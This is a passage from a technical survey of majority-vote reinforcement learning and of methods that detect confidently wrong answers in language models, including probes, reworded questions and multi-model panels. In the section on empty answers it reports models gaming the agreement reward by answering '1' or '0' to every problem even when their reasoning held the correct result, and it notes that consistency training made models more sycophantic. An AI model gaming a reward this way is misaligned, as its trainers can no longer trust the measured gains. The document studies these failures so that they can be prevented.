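On the MATH-500 problems that ended up degraded or always wrong for the Llama model, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the final third. The feedback in the aluminum example cannot fully explain this decline, because it would have strengthened a correct answer that was winning. Some votes will have gone wrong by chance, but updates from other problems probably caused much of the decline, since the model uses the same weights for every problem.

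The winning answers changed often from step to step at first, then settled before accuracy fell. Someone watching only for stability would have mistaken this warning sign for progress. While the winning answers were still changing often, the correct answer made up 41.1% of the Llama model's samples on MATH-500, compared with 3.3% after the votes settled.

### Empty answers

A model can also maximise agreement by giving the same answer to every question, regardless of the answers it originally gave. Its samples then always match, so it always receives the full reward.

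Shafayat and colleagues saw this on their third training set, DAPO, which has 17,398 mostly competition-level problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as in training with correct answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed just as the reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model was writing a few incoherent tokens followed by the answer 1, whatever the problem.

The same thing happened outside mathematics. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with majority-vote rewards. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, it answered 0 to a problem about a sucrose solution and to another about a moment of inertia, and received the full reward each time. Its written reasoning contained the correct answers, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k. The model could still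 solve these problems, but the reward depended only on the final answer.

A model that gives the same empty answer to unrelated questions is easy to notice, but one with entrenched false majorities can look as if it has learned successfully, because its answer to each question is plausible. The usual training curves do not always distinguish the two. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where its initial accuracy was 0.8%. Its majority answers were almost all wrong throughout training. The share of samples that agreed with the majority approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement of wrong majorities. That is likely given the low initial accuracy, but a model that had settled on one empty answer would produce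 the same curves.

### Repairs that use only the model's samples

The simplest way to prevent empty answers is to stop updating the labels. Shafayat and colleagues stored the original model's majority votes and used them as labels throughout training. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy. Answering 1 to everything now earns little reward, because few of the stored labels are 1. But if the stored label is "aluminum", training still pushes the model from giving that answer 60% of the time towards giving it 100% of the time.

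They also trained on only the third of DAPO questions on which the original model's votes agreed most, a selection that needs no answer key. The model did not collapse in three passes through the data. On a similar easy subset, chosen with an answer key, the reward quickly reached about 0.9, which left little to gain from further agreement. Filtering by agreement removes questions with divided votes, but it would keep any question that the model consistently gets wrong.

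Yan and colleagues withhold the label when the consensus is weak. This addresses a real flaw in the training algorithm. If a share f of the samples matches the label, each of them gets a score of

√((1 − f)/f).

A winning answer with only 20% of the samples therefore scores 2, while one with 90% scores 0.33, so training reinforces the least reliable winning answers most strongly per sample. Yan and colleagues' method, SCRL, accepts a label only if the top answer has at least 37.5% of the samples and leads the next by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalises answers that are both rare (under 12.5% of samples) and produced with above-average token uncertainty.

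With 32 samples per problem, SCRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 to 26.9%, compared with 16.8% for TTRL. On Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, TTRL peaked at 14.5% before getting worse, while SCRL reached 41.6%. But for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL did slightly worse than TTRL on Minerva (29.5% against 31.6%). Yan and colleagues suggest that the model's answers varied so much that it rarely got a label to learn from.

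None of this would stop the false majority in the aluminum example. An answer with 60% of the samples leads any rival by at least 20 points, so it passes both tests. If training then pushed "magnesium" below 12.5%, SCRL could start to penalise the correct answer.

Wang and colleagues make updates gentler when the vote is close, and acknowledge that without outside information a wrong but decisive majority can look reliable. Their method also stores a model's samples the first time they are unanimous. If a different answer wins a later vote on the same question, the method trains the model back towards the stored answer. This raised the Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4% by preventing it from forgetting correct answers, but it would equally preserve a wrong answer, such as "aluminum", if the samples were unanimous.

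Lin and colleagues come closest to targeting false majorities. Their method reduces rewards while the winning answer keeps changing, gives small rewards to runner-up answers that get at least a quarter of the samples, and sometimes skips questions whose votes were once contested but have settled. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over four benchmarks from 42.3% to 45.5%. If a question was never contested, the method can only reduce the reward slightly and temporarily, whether the answer is right or wrong.

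Preparing the model may matter as much as changing the reward. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, only models specialised in mathematics improved reliably with majority-vote rewards. Llama-3.2-3B did so only after further training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked solutions with correct final answers. A better-prepared model starts with fewer false majorities, but this preparation relied on answers that someone had already checked.

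### Weighting votes by tool checks

Liao and colleagues add evidence from outside the vote. A second language model turns each sampled solution into a short Python program, runs it, and checks whether the result matches the solution's answer. In the best setting, a sample that passes gets five votes instead of one.

Suppose six of ten samples give the same wrong answer and four give the right one. Each sample that passes the check counts as five votes, and each of the others counts as one. If two right samples pass and no wrong ones do, the right answer wins 12 votes to 6. It still wins 12 to 10 if one wrong sample also passes, but loses 14 to 12 if two do. The check can help only if it passes right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones and at least one sample contains the right answer.

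The checks improved on TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. The checker was right about only 73.2% of that model's samples, which is why giving extra votes to samples that passed worked better than discarding every sample that failed. When the checker was too weak at writing code, the labels became less stable than under plain voting.

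The method also worked on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The checker translated each solution into formal constraints for a logic solver. TTRL reduced accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, and the checks raised it to 78.5%. A program cannot calculate who won an award, so for factual questions the equivalent of the Python check is looking the answer up.

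### The case for training on consistency

These failures come from rewarding agreement among answers to the same question. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li et al., 2026) argues for training on a broader kind of consistency, across a model's answers to different questions. For example, a model's answer to a factual question should not change when the user mentions a preferred answer. If a model accepts that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, it should reject the claim that the Meiji era was part of the feudal period.

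They score a set of answers as 0 if it satisfies the required relation and −1 if it does not, and propose maximising

ordinary training objective + λ × average consistency score,

where λ sets how much consistency counts. Their main argument is that many faults are invisible in any single answer. A flattering reply may look reasonable until someone compares it with what the model told a user who held the opposite view. They also argue that relations are easier to specify than correct answers, since another model can often tell that two statements conflict without knowing which is true.

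This is a stronger test than repeated sampling. A model might answer "aluminum" every time but, when asked separately, answer that magnesium is a lighter structural metal. Sampling the first question ten times would not reveal the conflict. A consistency score covering both questions would, but it would not show which answer to change. Training could raise the score by switching the first answer to magnesium or by teaching the model to answer that magnesium is heavier. Which change is easier depends on how firmly each answer is established in the model, and a consistent falsehood is by definition firmly established.

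Pres and colleagues accept that a model can achieve consistency trivially, for example by giving answers so cautious that they never contradict one another. They therefore want to combine consistency with objectives based on correct data or external rewards, or at least limit how far the model can drift. They also cite an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models more sycophantic. So their proposal supports using consistency in addition to outside evidence, but gives little support to using majority votes as the only reward.

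### Factual questions and abstention

Most of the evidence on majority-vote rewards comes from mathematics, where these rewards have the best chance of working. Practice on one problem can improve the reasoning used on another, whereas learning which structural metal is lightest does little to help a model recall who won an award. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that TTRL raised accuracy across five models by an average of 10 points on AMC, a set of competition mathematics problems, but by only 1 point on the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Most of the models began close to the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA-Diamond, so they had little knowledge for majority voting to reinforce.

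None of these experiments gave the model the option to abstain. If "I don't know" counted as an answer in the vote, a model could agree with itself perfectly by giving that empty answer to every question. If it were excluded from the vote, abstaining would never earn a reward and the model would learn to guess. When An and Xu removed the reward for correct answers, their Qwen model abstained on almost everything, although their reward worked differently from a majority vote.

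Majority-vote training can also spoil agreement as a signal even when accuracy does not collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its accuracy held up, but by the end it gave the same answer every time it attempted nearly any given problem, so any error left on those problems is a consistent falsehood. A developer who wants to use agreement to decide where a model should abstain therefore needs to measure agreement before any training that rewards it.

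## Altered questions and internal activations

Once a model's answers agree, asking the same question again adds little evidence. A developer with access to only that model can still learn more by changing the question or by examining what the model computes before it writes an answer.

### Rewording the question

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that repeatedly answers that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13 and therefore not prime. The number is prime, and the same model answered correctly when asked "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?"

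Their method has a language model write ten rewordings of a question and check that each keeps the meaning. The model under test answers each rewording once. A language model then compares every new question and answer, as a pair, with the original pair. Comparing answers alone would not work, because "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "yes" to "Does 3691 have other factors?" The score is the share of pairs that conflict with the original. (The full method also puts the questions to a second model.)

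| AUROC for GPT-3.5 | Repeating the question | Rewording it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prime numbers | 0.659 | 0.994 |
| US senators | 0.561 | 0.997 |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 |
| Natural Questions | 0.705 | 0.772 |

The near-perfect results in the first two rows are weak evidence because every number in the first set is prime and the correct answer to every question about senators is "no". If rewording made the model answer "yes" to any question about primes, the method would score perfectly on the first set. The gain of about seven points on the other two sets is more realistic, but those sets do not separate consistent errors from scattered ones.

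Rewording a question should help most when the error depends on a particular phrase, as with the model that named the Arctic fox only under certain prompts. But a model that has firmly linked aluminum with lightness will probably still answer "aluminum" when asked "Which common structural metal weighs least?"

### Asking about related facts

A model that always answers "aluminum" may still correctly give aluminum's density as about 2.7 grams per cubic centimetre and magnesium's as about 1.7. Asking for the densities would then reveal a conflict that rewording the original question might miss.

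*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) measures such conflicts with questions that ask a model to choose between two candidates. Two further questions test whether the model knows the fact that rules out the wrong candidate and the fact that supports the right one. A version of Claude labelled "Claude-low" answered both factual questions correctly in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong candidate in 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors, so most of the errors occurred even though the model could state the relevant facts separately. Knowing the facts still helped, since the error rate calculated from these figures is about 40% when the model missed at least one of them. Some of the errors made despite knowing both facts may have been inconsistent, because a single wrong choice does not show that the model would repeat it.

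Stable errors can also come from a misleading passage in the prompt. To test for this on TriviaQA, *When the Wrong Key Wins* repeats the question without the passage and compares the likelihoods of the correct and wrong answers. It attributes a stable error to distraction only if the model then assigns a much higher likelihood to the correct answer. For arithmetic word problems, it removes the story and has the model complete only the chain of calculations.

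### Neighbor-Consistency Belief

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, combine answers to related questions into a score called Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB). If a model answers the main question correctly with frequency p, and m related questions with frequencies p₁ to pₘ, then

NCB = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m).

A model scores 0.71 if it always gets the main question right and gets four related questions right 100%, 100%, 50% and 50% of the time. If it gets any one of the four wrong every time, it scores zero.

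They built a set of 2,000 facts, each with about eight related questions on prerequisites, logical implications and associated topics. They sampled 30 answers to each main question and ten to each related one, then selected the facts that a model got right essentially every time. They then added misleading context to the prompt. In one test, simulated peers named a wrong answer or discussed true facts about it, such as facts about Leibniz when the correct answer was Newton. In another, the misleading material came from sources of varying credibility.

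In a pilot on 995 facts that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples, such interference reduced accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. The main tests were milder. The table compares the 35% of facts with the lowest NCB scores to the 35% with the highest.

| Relative fall in accuracy | Peers: low NCB | Peers: high NCB | Sources: low NCB | Sources: high NCB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 16.0% | 20.5% | 12.8% |
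| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 17.6% | 24.3% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 22.6% | 11.3% | 22.1% | 12.3% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 28.3% | 18.7% | 19.3% | 11.8% |

Facts with high scores were more stable on all four models. The gap showed no clear trend with size among Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Asking the model to reconsider its answer usually helped. It reduced Qwen3's loss on low-NCB facts under peer pressure from 28.8% to 16.0%. Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. It raised the same loss for Qwen2.5 from 25.7% to 31.6%.

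### Fragility and falsehood

The main tests used only facts the models already answered correctly, so these experiments show that some correct answers are fragile, but not that fragile answers tend to be false. Calculating NCB also requires an answer key for both the main and the related questions.

Using fragility as a sign of falsehood could also discard many correct answers. In the earlier tally, a model gave unanimous answers to 560 questions, 500 correctly and 60 incorrectly. Suppose that under pressure it abandoned all 60 wrong answers, but also 66% of the correct ones, in line with the pilot. Declining every abandoned answer would then remove the 60 wrong answers and about 330 correct ones.

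In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of a model's beliefs depends on familiarity. They tested 21 models on true statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Before each statement, they placed 100 statements with no real-world truth value. Some came from well-known fiction, such as a claim about the location of Bikini Bottom, while others used invented names, such as "Norminsk". After the statements with invented names, models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. They generally abandoned fewer after the familiar fiction. The statements that models abandoned were often ambiguous, technical or about obscure subjects.

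This suggests that a popular misconception would pass a pressure test more easily than an obscure truth, although Dies and colleagues tested only true statements.

Checking whether a model's related answers are consistent with each other would not require an answer key. It could catch an isolated error, such as the answer "aluminum" from a model that gives the correct densities. But it would miss a misconception that the model applies consistently, such as the implanted 450°F baking temperature if it appeared in every related answer.

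Xu and colleagues also developed a way to make answers more stable, called Structure-Aware Training. They first taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts it had previously got wrong, then made two copies. A frozen copy, the teacher, sees only the question. The other copy, the student, sees the same question after related or irrelevant text, and training minimises the difference between their answer distributions:

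KL(P_teacher(answer | question) ‖ P_student(answer | context, question)).

The student therefore learns to give the same answer whatever text comes first. Its accuracy was 93.0% without interference. Under the stress tests, it averaged 60.6%, compared with 30.9% and 33.4% for two ordinary ways of teaching the facts.

This formula does not check whether the teacher's answer is correct. If the teacher always said "aluminum", the student would learn to keep saying it even after reading evidence for magnesium. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method could make incorrect information harder to correct. It is useful for facts that someone has already verified, but risky for answers selected only because they agree with each other.

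### Entropy and energy beneath the answer

A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The last step converts the final activations into one raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(token i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ).

One simple measure of uncertainty is final-layer entropy, the entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over the answer. For a 90–10 split between "aluminum" and "magnesium", it is 0.33 nats even if every sampled answer is "aluminum", so it can reveal uncertainty that a small sample missed. At 99.9% for "aluminum", it falls to 0.008 nats, which suggests near-certainty whether or not the answer is true.

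*Semantic Energy* uses the logits before softmax. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 30 and 20 give the same split as 12 and 2. The method treats the higher pair as a sign that the model has had more training on such material. When all the sampled answers have the same meaning, the uncertainty score is the negative of the average logit of their tokens:

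U = −(1/n) Σ (average logit in answer i), for n answers.

The paper reports results for questions where all the samples agreed. Semantic entropy gives all these questions the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

| Unanimous answers only | AUROC of Semantic Energy | Share of answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese questions | 0.667 | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.621 | 25% |
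| ERNIE-21B, Chinese questions | 0.589 | 23% |
| ERNIE-21B, TriviaQA | 0.658 | 14% |

The last column follows from the paper's precision-recall results, because a score that is the same for every answer has an average precision equal to the share of correct answers. These error rates show how much unanimous answers need another check. Semantic Energy helps somewhat, but its average AUROC of 0.63 means it misorders more than a third of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

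The standard training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly determine the overall level of the logits. The link between that level and accuracy is an observed pattern. If high logits mainly reflect familiarity, a familiar misconception could score well.

### Probes

A probe uses activations from an earlier stage. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in the activation list h by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the result into a probability that the answer is correct:

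p(correct) = σ(w · h + b).

Researchers learn the weights w and the constant b from answers that they have already marked right or wrong.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found the strongest signal at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe there had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the end of the response and 0.75 for the best method based on token scores. But probes rarely did better than token scores on a different kind of task from the one they were trained on. They transferred mainly between tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

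Several results suggest that probes can help with unanimous answers. Tan and colleagues' probes detected consistent errors well above chance. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found that many of Qwen3-4B's answers on TriviaQA had a semantic entropy of zero, but that a probe gave these answers a wide range of risk scores, often higher for the wrong ones. The probe's overall AUROC was 0.89, against 0.84 for semantic entropy. For Llama-3.2-3B, semantic entropy did better, at 0.88 against 0.81 for the probe. Combining the two signals generally improved decisions about when to abstain, though the clearest exception was a difficult set of medical questions.

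How much probes help also depends on the type of error. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined financial questions and found that probes helped most among confident answers, with the largest advantage on calculation and sign errors. Calculation errors, where the model had the right figures but got a wrong result, made up 38% to 53% of confident errors. The probe helped less when the model selected the wrong figure, which is closer to a false answer about a fact.

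Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, give a lower estimate of how much activations help. They built a strong detector from the signals available in a model's output. Adding the model's activations raised AUROC by only 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice.

A small average gain could come from a larger gain on consistent falsehoods. Overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each type of error, weighted by how common the type is. If consistent falsehoods are 16% of errors, as in the ledger, raising their AUROC from 0.50 to 0.75 adds 0.04 overall. The multiple-choice result could reflect an improvement of that size. But even if the whole open-ended gain came from consistent falsehoods, their AUROC would have risen by only 0.025.

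### How often the right answer ranks higher internally

A probe can catch an error just by giving the model's answer a low score. If the probe also gives the correct answer a higher score, that is stronger evidence that the model has stored the fact.

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and used a probe to select one. The table covers questions where one wrong answer made up at least half the samples and the correct answer appeared at least once.

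| Share correct | Answer at temperature 0 | Random sample | Probe's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, base | 3% | 20% | 27% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 6% | 18% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11% | 15% | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12% | 22% | 43% |

In one case, Mistral-7B-Instruct was asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000 and answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe correctly chose Blaenavon. At that rate, ten sampled answers would all be "Caerleon" about 71% of the time, so agreement-based training would probably have used the wrong answer as a target.

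Most questions in the table were less one-sided. In the random-sample column, about a fifth of the answers were correct on average, so ten samples would often have revealed some disagreement. On questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct usually answered correctly, the probe was less accurate than majority vote, choosing the right answer 89% of the time compared with 99%.

If the correct answer never appears, the probe cannot choose it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, got around this by adding the correct answer themselves. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions each on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers per question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as

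K = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

They compute K once with a probe and once with scores based on the model's token probabilities, including its judgement of whether an answer is true. If the probe gives a higher K, they call the difference hidden knowledge. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than the K from the best token-probability score. The difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

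On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The probe still ranked the added correct answer above every wrong one on about 16% of those questions, or 9% of all questions.

A less extreme example is the question of who produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The reference answer is "Volvo Buses", and "Volvo" also counts as correct. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, probably because a BMW engine has the same name, and gave "Volvo" about 1%. It never produced "Volvo Buses" in its 1,000 samples. When asked to judge the answers, it gave "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" the same score, 0.98. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" 0.47 and "BMW" 0.02.

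The probe is unlikely to have succeeded simply by favouring answers to which the model assigns high probability. Its correct training examples were answers the model gave at temperature 0, and its incorrect ones came from high-temperature sampling, so training would, if anything, have led it to rate answers the model almost never produces as less likely to be correct.

The 16% is still only a rough guide to consistent falsehoods, because a model that names hundreds of different wrong authors also counts as never being right. A direct estimate would restrict the test to questions with one dominant wrong answer and add the correct answer where it was missing.

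### Truth unsaid and falsehood believed

The Volvo example is a favourable case for a probe, because the model seems to represent the correct answer internally but usually produces another. A developer who doesn't know the correct answer could still use the probe's low score for "BMW" to set the training target to "I don't know".

A probe has much less evidence for detecting a falsehood if the model represents it as true, as with most of the falsehoods Slocum and colleagues implanted. If a model has learned "aluminum" in the same way, a probe for what the model represents as true should classify that answer as true.

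Some probes might still flag the error by detecting that the model often fails on that kind of question. Phillips and colleagues' probe can learn this from activations on the question, before the model has answered, without any information about whether a particular answer is true. Gekhman and colleagues likewise caution that success at classifying single answers may reflect uncertainty rather than knowledge. Such a warning is useful for obscure biomedical questions, but it is less likely to appear for a familiar misconception about an otherwise easy subject.

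A failed probe does not prove that the model believes the falsehood, either. The model may lack the fact, or its activations may represent the fact in a form that a simple probe cannot use.

### Why consistency does not identify knowledge inside a model

All these probes learn from labelled answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a way to train one without labels, called contrast-consistent search. It turns a question into two opposite statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". If a probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, the method minimises

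(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is zero when either probability is zero, which discourages the probe from giving both statements 50%. The hope was that few things other than knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies both conditions. Let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 otherwise, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term becomes (h − h)² = 0, and the second is zero because either h or 1 − h is zero. A probe that accepts "aluminum" and rejects "magnesium" gets a perfect score, and so does a probe that does the reverse.

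The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them, so the paper also tests this on film reviews using Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The label-free methods were supposed to learn whether a review was positive, but they did no better than chance at that and often learned which word was present. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion, although they may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

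In another experiment, Alice answered correctly except about companies, which she disliked. Almost half the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave her wrong answer about companies. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have similar trouble, because a model that predicts human writing benefits from representing what various people believe. A person's beliefs can be perfectly consistent even if they include a popular misconception.

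Probes trained with labels worked well throughout these experiments, so the information was present in the activations. Training on consistency alone did not ensure that the probe used that information. Training on labels can, but only if the labels are accurate. If the people who write the labels share a misconception, the probe will learn to classify it as true.

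## Using other models as a check

A second model can expose a consistent falsehood if it has not learned the same one. In the preprint of their study, Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. The published version compares Qwen2.5-7B with five other models. Each shared 5% to 14% of Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors on TriviaQA and 13% to 29% on SciQ.

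In these figures, the second model shares an error only if all sixteen of its answers repeat it, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time would usually not count as sharing the error. A low overlap also doesn't show that the second model would give the right answer, although even a different wrong answer would raise doubt about the first model's answer.

### A probe on a second model's activations

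Tan and colleagues use the second model as a reader. The first model answers a question, and a probe on its activations at the last token of the answer gives an error score, s₁. The second model then reads the same question and answer, and a separate probe on its activations gives another score, s₂. The final score is

(1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂,

where λ is the weight between 0 and 1 that works best on a validation set. If the first probe gives "aluminum" an error score of 0.2, the second gives it 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the combined score is 0.5. Both probes learn from answers that someone has marked right or wrong, so the method needs labels as well as access to both models' activations.

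Averaged over the four models and two question sets that Tan and colleagues tested, the second probe helped most with consistent errors:

| Average AUROC | First model's probe | Both probes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent errors, other question set | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Consistent errors, same question set | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Scattered errors, other question set | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The second model might help because it is different or simply because it is stronger. When Qwen2.5-72B read Qwen2.5-7B's answers on SciQ, the best λ was 1, which gives no weight to the 7B model's probe, so that gain came from the larger model's strength. Two models with 3 billion parameters, one Qwen and one Llama, give better evidence that difference matters. Alone, their probes both scored 0.81, slightly below the 0.825 of Qwen2.5-7B's own probe. Combining Qwen2.5-7B's probe with the small Qwen model's raised the score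 to 0.836, and combining it with the small Llama model's raised it to 0.845. So a model from another family seems to add more, but the difference is small and comes from one test.

### Pooling the answers of several models

Other methods need only the models' answers. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, divide a budget of about 40 samples evenly among several models, pool the answers and group them by meaning. The largest group supplies the final answer, and the entropy over the groups, which they call consortium entropy, measures the uncertainty. Suppose four models give ten answers each. If one always says "aluminum" and the other three always say "magnesium", each model has an entropy of zero on its own, but the pool has

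−(0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75) ≈ 0.56 nats.

That entropy is above the lower thresholds in Tjandra and colleagues' abstention training, so the first model would be trained to respond "I don't know the answer". If all four models always say "aluminum", the entropy is still zero.

Till and colleagues tested teams drawn from 15 models on 11 tasks, mostly multiple-choice. Among 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models, 92% had a higher AUROC than their best member achieved alone with the full sampling budget. The gains were modest, averaging 1.8% over the best member and 5.6% over the median one. Among teams that were evenly matched but not necessarily strong, only 68% beat their best member, because weak models often disagreed with correct answers. Till and colleagues acknowledge that several models that share a falsehood can outvote a single expert model. Their results do not separate consistent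 errors from scattered ones.

Larger gains appear in mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Ning Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. In the cross-model method, models from different families each solve the problem once without seeing the 12 solutions, and their most common answer determines which solution is chosen. The alternatives included four verifiers, which are models other researchers had trained to score solutions.

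| Accuracy | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of the 12 solutions | 36.7% | 95.2% | 33.3% |
| Best trained verifier | 56.7% | 95.6% | 32.3% |
| Cross-model panel | 56.7% | 96.6% | 35.9% |
| Best possible choice | 56.7% | 98.6% | 53.0% |

The panel did at least as well as every trained verifier, but its leads over the best verifier on MATH-500 and GPQA were small enough to be noise. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 20-point gain over the majority vote is a difference of six problems.

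The panel fails when every member gives the same wrong answer. Liu models how often this happens. In the simplest case, a wrong model picks one popular wrong answer with probability s, and a panel of M models is unanimously wrong at a rate of

P(all M are wrong) × s^M.

If four models all fail on 20% of questions and s is 0.8, they give the same wrong answer on about 8% of questions. If s is 0.3, the rate is under 0.2%. In practice, a four-model panel was unanimously wrong on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options per question.

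The 3.0% figure understates the risk because the panel rarely agreed on GPQA. When it did agree, it was wrong 23% of the time on GPQA, 30% on MMLU-Pro and 0.5% on MATH-500. Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro rate to multiple choice forcing wrong answers to coincide. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GPQA has fewer options, which should make wrong answers coincide more often, yet its rate is lower. The panel's accuracy on both multiple-choice sets (37% and 46%) was surprisingly low for models of this strength, so faults in the prompts or marking may account for some of the shared errors.

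### Voting when most models are wrong

Condorcet's jury theorem is an old justification for voting among models. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) apply it to AI in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. If five advisers are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. When all five agree, they are right 98.6% of the time. The user can't tell from agreement alone whether a unanimous answer is right, so they rely on independent errors to make unanimous wrong answers rare.

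Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested voting on questions where no program can check the answer. They took 25 samples per question from each of five models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, and pooled them into 125 votes. All the questions had two possible answers, and they covered facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. Besides majority vote, they also tried taking the most confident answer, weighting votes by stated confidence, weighting them by predicted popularity, and the "surprisingly popular" rule. None of these methods consistently improved on a single sample.

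Drazen Prelec and colleagues published the surprisingly popular rule in 2017 for cases where the majority is wrong. Each voter answers the question and also predicts how others will vote. The rule then picks the answer that got more votes than the voters predicted. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% to agree. The other 20% know that it is Harrisburg, but also know the common mistake, so they expect 80% to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is

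0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%.

Philadelphia got only 80%, less than predicted, so the rule rejects it.

The rule needs a minority that gives the correct answer and also predicts the majority's mistake. Suppose four of five models answer "aluminum" and predict that 95% of models will agree, while the fifth correctly answers "magnesium" but predicts that only 10% will answer "aluminum". The average prediction for aluminum is then 78%. Its actual share is higher, at 80%, so the rule picks the wrong answer. With a single model that always answers "aluminum", there is no minority. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that language models rarely have the necessary mix of knowledge and foresight. They found that models were much better at predicting other models' votes than at judging which answer was correct.

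One of their arguments is weaker. On the expert questions, doing the opposite of what the rule recommended was right 80% of the time, which they take as evidence that the rule's signal pointed away from the truth. But the models were right on only 10% to 28% of these two-option questions, so almost any rule that reversed their answers would have scored well. (An appendix describes large gains from the ordinary rule on these questions, which the results for individual models do not support.)

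The study was also too small to detect gains as modest as those Till and colleagues reported. It used 35 expert questions and 100 questions of each other type, so most results have a margin of error of roughly eight to ten points. The common-sense results also look unreliable. For three of the four models tested, majority vote scored more than 20 points below the average single answer, which would require close votes on most questions. Close votes would often produce different winners at different sampling temperatures, but the winning answer changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases.

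Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, also asks voters to predict one another's answers. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Shuo Liu applied it to four models' judgements of 871 code-review items. Every variant was about one point less accurate than majority vote but reduced calibration error by 21% to 32%. Such a score might therefore help to set a threshold for abstaining, but better calibration does not show that it can tell one unanimous answer from another.

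### How often models share a wrong answer

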